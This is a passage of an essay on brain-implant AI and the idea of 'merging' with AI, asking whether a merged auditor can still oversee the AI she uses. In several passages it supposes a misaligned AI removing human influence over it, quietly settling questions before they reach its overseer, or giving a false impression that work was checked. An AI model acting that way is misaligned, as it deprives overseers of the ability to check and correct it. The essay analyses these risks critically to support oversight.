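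The hardest problem is that other people's interests are at stake besides the overseer's. Suppose the implant shows that the reviewer was half asleep when she approved ten shortlists. Loyalty and confidentiality would suggest keeping this from her employer, who might dismiss her, but the rejected applicants would want someone to check those shortlists again. A device that served only her could therefore conceal a failure of oversight, though she would be under constant surveillance if it served only the company.

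Professional rules offer a partial answer, since lawyers and doctors may sometimes disclose a confidence to prevent serious harm. The implant could alert the reviewer that she was too tired and prompt her to repeat the ten reviews. If she refused, it could notify the company that those approvals needed a second check, without giving the reason or sending any brain data. The company would still learn something about her, but much less than the recordings contain. For this to work, the law would have to define in advance what the device must do for people other than its user.

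## Whether merging with an AI blurs who the principal is

A duty of loyalty makes sense only if the user and the AI in her interface are separate parties. Advocates of merging hope to end that separation. They argue that an AI coupled closely enough to humans would share their goals, so humans would no longer need to control it from outside.

### The case for merging

In a 2017 blog post called "The Merge," Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team whose members care about each other. Otherwise humanity might serve only as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence," a phrase that *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) quotes. A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed.

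Altman also thought the merge had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds affect how they feel. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, disagreed and pointed out that Altman assumed the machines would want to bring people with them. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, still expected a merge, but a slow one in which some people "plug in" and many others live much as they do now.

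Musk explained his version to the writer Tim Urban in 2017 for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. His argument has five steps:

1. AI will greatly surpass human abilities, and people will not stop building it.
2. An AI that is separate from people and far more intelligent might pursue aims that harm them.
3. Slow communication keeps the AI separate, because people typing with their thumbs can't keep up with it.
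4. Faster communication would integrate the two, until the AI felt like part of the person.
5. If AI were linked to the will of a large number of people, it would produce outcomes that a large number of people want.

Musk imagined billions of people, each with an AI extension, making decisions about the future together. Each would be very powerful, but the others would keep any one of them in check. When Urban objected that computers would still think far faster than people, Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct." The idea of being an AI made sense to Urban one night, but he couldn't explain it to a friend the next day.

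MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* criticized Musk for never showing how to get from existing devices to the one he described. In 2017, Musk estimated that people without disabilities could use such a device in 8 to 10 years. Most of that time has passed, and the trials still enroll only patients.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2023 that someone will eventually build superintelligent AI unless a world government is powerful enough to stop every small group from trying. He thought people using tools with their hands could not compete with a machine that thinks a thousand times faster, so he favored much closer cooperation between people and computers, beginning with brain interfaces that cut the delay between them from seconds to milliseconds. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's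 Next Leap* also proposes fusing with machines, partly because strict limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance.

Buterin's safety argument is more specific than Altman's or Musk's. He reasons that if people give feedback at each step of a decision, they have less incentive to leave the high-level planning to the AI, which gives it fewer chances to act against human values. But a shorter communication delay would not reduce the time people need to judge each step, so a fast AI would have to wait for them or go on without them. They could judge whole plans instead, but they can already do that at a screen.

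### Three things a merge could mean

niplav objects that nobody has published a clear account of what merging with an AI would involve, and finds that most proposals amount to faster interaction. The word "merge" has at least three meanings, which an example can separate.

Suppose an AI keeps a company's accounts, and an auditor must tell the shareholders whether those accounts are accurate. The AI's developer also supplies the auditor's implant, which runs the same AI. The AI has counted a $2 million sale in December, although the goods didn't leave the warehouse until January.

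If merging means faster tool use, the implant shows the auditor the shipping record as soon as she wonders when the goods left, and she decides what the record means. If it means shared control, her brain signals and the AI's own estimate jointly determine whether the sale gets flagged. If it means becoming one agent, she and the AI have a single set of goals, and she experiences the AI's conclusion about the sale as her own thought.

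niplav describes two kinds of shared control that are more precise than most merge proposals. People with brain interfaces could do the long-term planning while the AI handled short-term steps, since long-term plans may be where a misaligned AI would do most damage. Or a person could overrule the AI's choice of action at any moment.

Musk's argument moves from people using AI faster to a person and an AI becoming one agent. More bandwidth would clearly speed up tool use, but the safety benefit depends on the person and the AI sharing goals, and he gives no reason why faster communication would make their goals converge. Two people haggling over a house can talk all day and still want different prices. A fast connection also carries influence in both directions, so it could bring the person's will into line with the AI's.

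### An AI as a third layer of the brain

Musk supports the last step by comparing the AI to the cortex. He pictures the brain as a limbic system, which produces urges and emotions, and a cortex, which reasons and plans. The AI would be a "tertiary layer," related to the cortex as the cortex is to the limbic system. A hungry person says "I'm hungry," not "my limbic system is hungry." Musk expects people to experience the AI's ideas as their own in the same way, and a disagreement with it as an inner debate.

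The comparison shows that systems with different abilities can belong to one person without the more sophisticated one getting rid of the other. But niplav calls it "leaky," because the limbic system and the cortex are not like two optimizers with different goals, one more intelligent than the other. The two brain systems also grow together, share a blood supply and die together. The accounting AI can run without the auditor, and its developer can copy or replace it overnight, so it lacks the shared fate that favors cooperation between parts of a brain.

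An example in Wait But Why makes the comparison more worrying. The neuroscientist Moran Cerf suggests that a brain interface could provide the pleasure of eating chocolate cake while the body received healthier food. Many people would welcome this, though it would satisfy the limbic system's craving without providing what the craving evolved to secure. In Musk's comparison, the human is in the limbic system's position. An AI could similarly give the auditor the satisfying feeling of having checked the December sale when nobody had checked it.

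niplav's strongest objection concerns an AI that doesn't share the person's goals. If she can interfere with its actions, she limits how far it can pursue its own goals, so it has a reason to remove her influence. Merging would therefore make AI safer only if the AI already shared human goals, or if it were not the kind of system that pursues a goal as far as it can. niplav assumes that dangerous AI would be of this kind, which is disputable, but advocates of merging also usually start from the fear that AI will have harmful goals of its own.

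An AI might still find a person useful. As long as the law requires an auditor's signature, the accounting AI would have reason to keep her signing while reducing her influence over what she signs. It could do this by settling more questions before they reached her, without taking direct control of her through brain stimulation, which niplav also fears.

### Why a merged judgment is a weaker check

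The case against using a merged person as an overseer can be set out as a short argument:

1. To check an AI, someone needs a judgment that the AI did not produce.
2. A merged person's judgment is partly the AI's.
3. So a merged person is a weaker check on that AI than the same person would be alone.

The argument needs two qualifications. First, an auditor always uses evidence that the company produced, and this doesn't make her judgment the company's. Likewise, a person merged with an AI can use its evidence and still judge for herself, but she needs some way to test that evidence against a source the AI doesn't control, such as the delivery company's receipt. Second, "weaker" is accurate only if the merge doesn't improve the person's own judgment enough to compensate.

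A simple model shows how much improvement would be necessary. Suppose the accounts contain 100 errors that the AI missed. Let *w* be the share of these for which the implant supplies the auditor's judgment, and *c* the share she catches when she judges for herself. If the implant's AI repeats all its earlier mistakes, then:

errors caught = 100 × (1 − *w*) × *c*

If an auditor judges everything herself and catches 60% of 100 errors, she finds 60. If the implant supplies half her judgments, she finds 30. If it also helps her catch 90% of the errors in the cases she still judges herself, she finds 45. Once the implant supplies more than 40% of her judgments, she finds fewer than 60 even if her own judgment is perfect.

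The AI might do better on a second look. If it caught a fifth of its earlier mistakes, the total of 30 would rise to 40. The company could get that benefit by running the AI twice, without an auditor.

The shareholders would want to know whether the AI truly shared the auditor's goals, even if, as someone who favors merging could argue, an AI that did would need no check. The merged auditor can't settle that for them, because her opinion of the AI comes partly from the AI itself.

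### Notebooks, calculators and the extended mind

A philosophical objection to the second premise is that people already think with notebooks, calculators and other tools they didn't make, and nobody concludes that an auditor who uses a calculator has lost their independence.

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that objects outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often turn a shape just to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They argue that if the implant's work counts as thinking, the button's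 should too, since the only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. They think he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as someone with a normal memory would have. The philosopher Brie Gertler notes that, on their view, a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses may also be part of how that person thinks.

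In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa reply with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that a thing doesn't start thinking because a thinker uses it, and they accuse Clark of confusing connection to a mind with being part of one. Piredda (2017), who defends the extended mind against them in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, notes that they accept extended thinking as a logical possibility but deny that it actually occurs. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark denies that he meant pencils could think. He replies that a single neuron doesn't think either, but it can be part of a system that does.

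An implanted AI is a harder case than a pencil because it draws its own conclusions. This makes it more plausible that some thinking happens in the device, but that thinking might belong to a second thinker rather than to the auditor.

Oversight doesn't depend on which side of this debate is right, because either way the auditor needs to know whether the implant will repeat the accounting AI's mistakes and who can change the implant's behavior. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the system under audit may be part of her mind, in which case she is partly auditing herself. On Adams and Aizawa's view, the system is outside her mind but has unusually close access to it.

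A calculator causes no trouble on either point. Anyone can check its arithmetic with another calculator, and its answers don't depend on whose accounts it is adding up. Otto's notebook is safe mainly because Otto wrote it. Clark and Chalmers also describe a twin of Otto who mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street, so he walks there. If Otto were investigating a company that could edit his notebook, he might walk to the wrong address whenever that served the company's interests.

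Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook is part of his mind partly because he trusts it automatically, without stopping to ask whether it is right. Checking an AI, like auditing accounts, requires asking that question, so the more automatically a person trusts an implant, the less suitable it is for checking the AI behind it.

However, their view would give the auditor a stronger complaint if the developer secretly altered the implant, because they suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

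### Who prevails in a disagreement

Three tests can show how far the human remains a separate overseer. The simplest is to check whose answer goes into the audit report when the auditor assigns the sale to January and the AI assigns it to December. She is still the overseer if the report uses her answer, but at most an adviser to the AI if it uses the AI's.

Disagreements should be weighted by what is at stake when they are counted, because the AI could give way on 99 trivial entries and prevail on the $2 million sale. The count should also continue for as long as she uses the implant, because niplav's argument about removing human influence implies that a power to overrule the AI might work on the first day and fail later.

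The test is hardest to apply to the kind of merge Musk wants. If the AI's conclusion feels like the auditor's own idea, she can't report that the AI changed her mind. The implant would have to record the AI's conclusion and hers separately before combining them, and if it can do that, the two haven't fully become one agent.

### Whether the human can disconnect

For the next test, the auditor switches the implant off and tries to continue. Clark and Chalmers would expect her performance to drop, because in the coupled systems they describe, removing the outside component reduces competence just as removing part of the brain would. A drop therefore doesn't prove that she has lost control, just as needing glasses to read doesn't stop people from judging for themselves what they read.

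Whether someone with an implant is still an overseer depends on which abilities she would keep without it. An auditor would still be one if, without the implant, she worked ten times more slowly but could see that the shipping date is wrong, ask a colleague for help and halt the accounts. She would not be one if the AI had reorganized the accounts around concepts that only it could follow. niplav predicts a problem of this kind, in which AI systems use increasingly alien abstractions that someone must translate for the human.

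Economic pressure could also make disconnecting unrealistic. At the TED 2026 conference, D. Scott Phoenix predicted that people will resist brain chips for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). If he is right, the auditor may be unable to keep her job if she switches off her implant.

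The same competition might later work against merged people. niplav points out that once an AI surpasses humans at most of a task, the human slows the pair down, and companies that use AI alone could outcompete those that keep humans involved. A person who merged to stay relevant might then have given up her independence for only a few years of employment.

### Whether the disconnected person endorses the decision

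In the third test, the auditor reviews her decisions with the implant off. She might stand by the December date, reject it or be unable to say whether she agrees with it. Doctors used a similar approach with the Parkinson's patient who chose between stimulation and being bedridden.

If she can't say, the AI didn't necessarily manipulate her. Otto couldn't confirm the museum's address without his notebook either, though the notebook was right. But the shareholders would have no reason to treat the decision as her judgment, and someone else should check it.

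Her rejection wouldn't prove the decision wrong, since she may be less able to follow a complicated contract without help. For a factual question, such as when the goods left the warehouse, she should check the records. Her unassisted answer deserves more weight on questions of values, such as how much risk the company should disclose to small investors. Her endorsement would also be limited evidence, because switching the implant off would not undo what she had learned from it.

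The tests give different results for the three kinds of merge:

| Test | Faster tool use | Shared control | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prevails in a disagreement? | The auditor | Depends on how the system combines the two judgments | No separate parties remain to disagree |
| Can she disconnect and still function? | Yes, but more slowly | Yes, for the parts she still does herself | Perhaps not |
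| Does she endorse the decision afterward? | She can check it against the records | She may not be able to explain parts of it | She may not be the one who made it |

### Whether the person survives the merge

The last entry in the table raises a question about personal identity. In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that someone who merges with AI might not survive. The being that wakes up might have the original person's memories and name but be someone else. She also warns that if microchips can't support consciousness, using them to replace the parts of the brain responsible for it would end the person's conscious life.

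Whether the person survives depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time, and philosophers disagree about that. If she survives as long as her brain does, an implant that leaves most of the brain intact poses little threat. But if survival requires continuity of memories, character and ways of thinking, a large or sudden enhancement could break that continuity. Schneider advises humility, because someone who buys an enhancement and turns out to be wrong about this can't undo it.

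This worry applies to the one-agent merge, not to the implants in current trials. Altman and Musk present merging as a way for humans to remain part of the future, but if the person who merges doesn't survive, merging won't have done that for her.

One reply is that survival may not be all or nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is how strongly a later person is connected to an earlier one through memory, intention and character. These connections come in degrees, and an education or a religious conversion can weaken them too. The shareholders could ask the auditor to qualify again after any major change to the implant. They appointed her for her judgment, so a large change in it concerns them whether or not she is still the same person.

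### Whose wishes the merged AI should serve

Even if the auditor survived and passed every test, the AI would then serve her goals, and a merge that aligned it perfectly with her could still leave it misaligned with everyone else. She is not its only rightful principal. The company bought the AI to keep its accounts, the shareholders rely on those accounts, and tax authorities and the public also have claims.

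The auditor might want to finish early, keep a valuable client or protect her reputation after an earlier mistake. An AI that fully shared her goals would help with those aims too. Because human auditors already have such conflicts of interest, US rules forbid them to own shares in the companies they audit and require the lead partner on an audit to change every five years. If the auditor and the AI became one agent, someone else would have to audit both.

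Musk's answer is to link AI to many people, so that it follows their combined will. But conflicting wishes don't simply add up. Suppose three people rank three policies for an AI:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Ana, Ben and Carla disagree about which policy the AI should follow. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever policy the AI follows, a majority would prefer another. A faster connection to them would only reveal the conflict sooner. They would still need a procedure for settling it, such as voting on the policies in an agreed order or reaching a bargain in which each gives something up.

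The sum would leave out people without implants. Altman expects many people to go on living much as they do now, and thinks society should set broad limits on what users can do with AI and decide what "collective alignment" means. Having society decide is more realistic than expecting many separate merges to produce the right outcome. But it makes the public a principal outside the merge, so people outside would still need ways to inspect and stop the AI.

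The supplier's interests matter too. According to *The Merge is a Business Plan*, OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's brain-interface startup, in January 2026. This gives a company that sells AI a financial interest in a device that might connect people to it, though the investment isn't evidence of wrongdoing. If many people's implants ran one company's AI, those people might share the AI's faults and would be much less able to keep each other in check than Musk supposes.

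In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin suggested a remedy for a related problem. He argued that app developers have an incentive to exploit their users, so people need protective software from someone else, whose business depends on satisfying them over the long term. He compared this software's role to a defense lawyer's. Such software could warn the auditor when her implant was steering her, but it would protect her interests rather than the shareholders'.

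### Responsibility for what a merged person does

If the merged auditor approves the false December sale, the shareholders will want to know who is responsible. The philosophers Stephen Rainey, Hannah Maslen and Julian Savulescu consider this question for simpler devices in *When Thinking Is Doing* (2020). They argue that the law should generally treat actions performed through a brain interface like any others. Where the law defines an action as a willed bodily movement, they would broaden the definition so that a person can't escape responsibility for a command just because no muscle moved.

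They allow that a user may deserve less blame than someone who did the same thing by hand if she can't fully control the brain activity that drives the device, or can't predict what the device will do in response.

For the auditor, this gives different answers depending on the kind of merge. If the implant only fetched the shipping record and she misread it, the mistake is hers. If the implant's AI suppressed a flag she was trying to raise, most of the blame belongs to the supplier, unless she knew the device did this and kept using it. Similarly, a driver who knows his brakes are failing is responsible for a crash even if he tried to brake.

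Jens Clausen and colleagues proposed in the journal *Science* in 2017 that any semi-autonomous device controlled by the brain should give its user a veto. A veto would protect other people and make responsibility clearer, since failing to stop an action is different from being unable to stop it. It would help less with an auditor who experiences the AI's conclusion as her own, because she has no reason to veto what she believes she has decided. Bradford Smith could take responsibility for his AI-drafted replies because he read each draft before posting it.

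Treating the user and the AI as one agent could also shield the supplier from liability. Musk told Urban that the AI layer would not be something people offload work to: "it's you." If a court accepted that description, the AI's errors would legally be the auditor's. The court could fine her or end her career, while the company that designed the AI, and could change it at any time, might owe nothing. To prevent this, the law could hold suppliers liable for whatever their software contributed to a decision, even if it felt like the user's own thought. Courts could apply such a rule only if the implant kept a record of the AI's contribution that the supplier could not alter.
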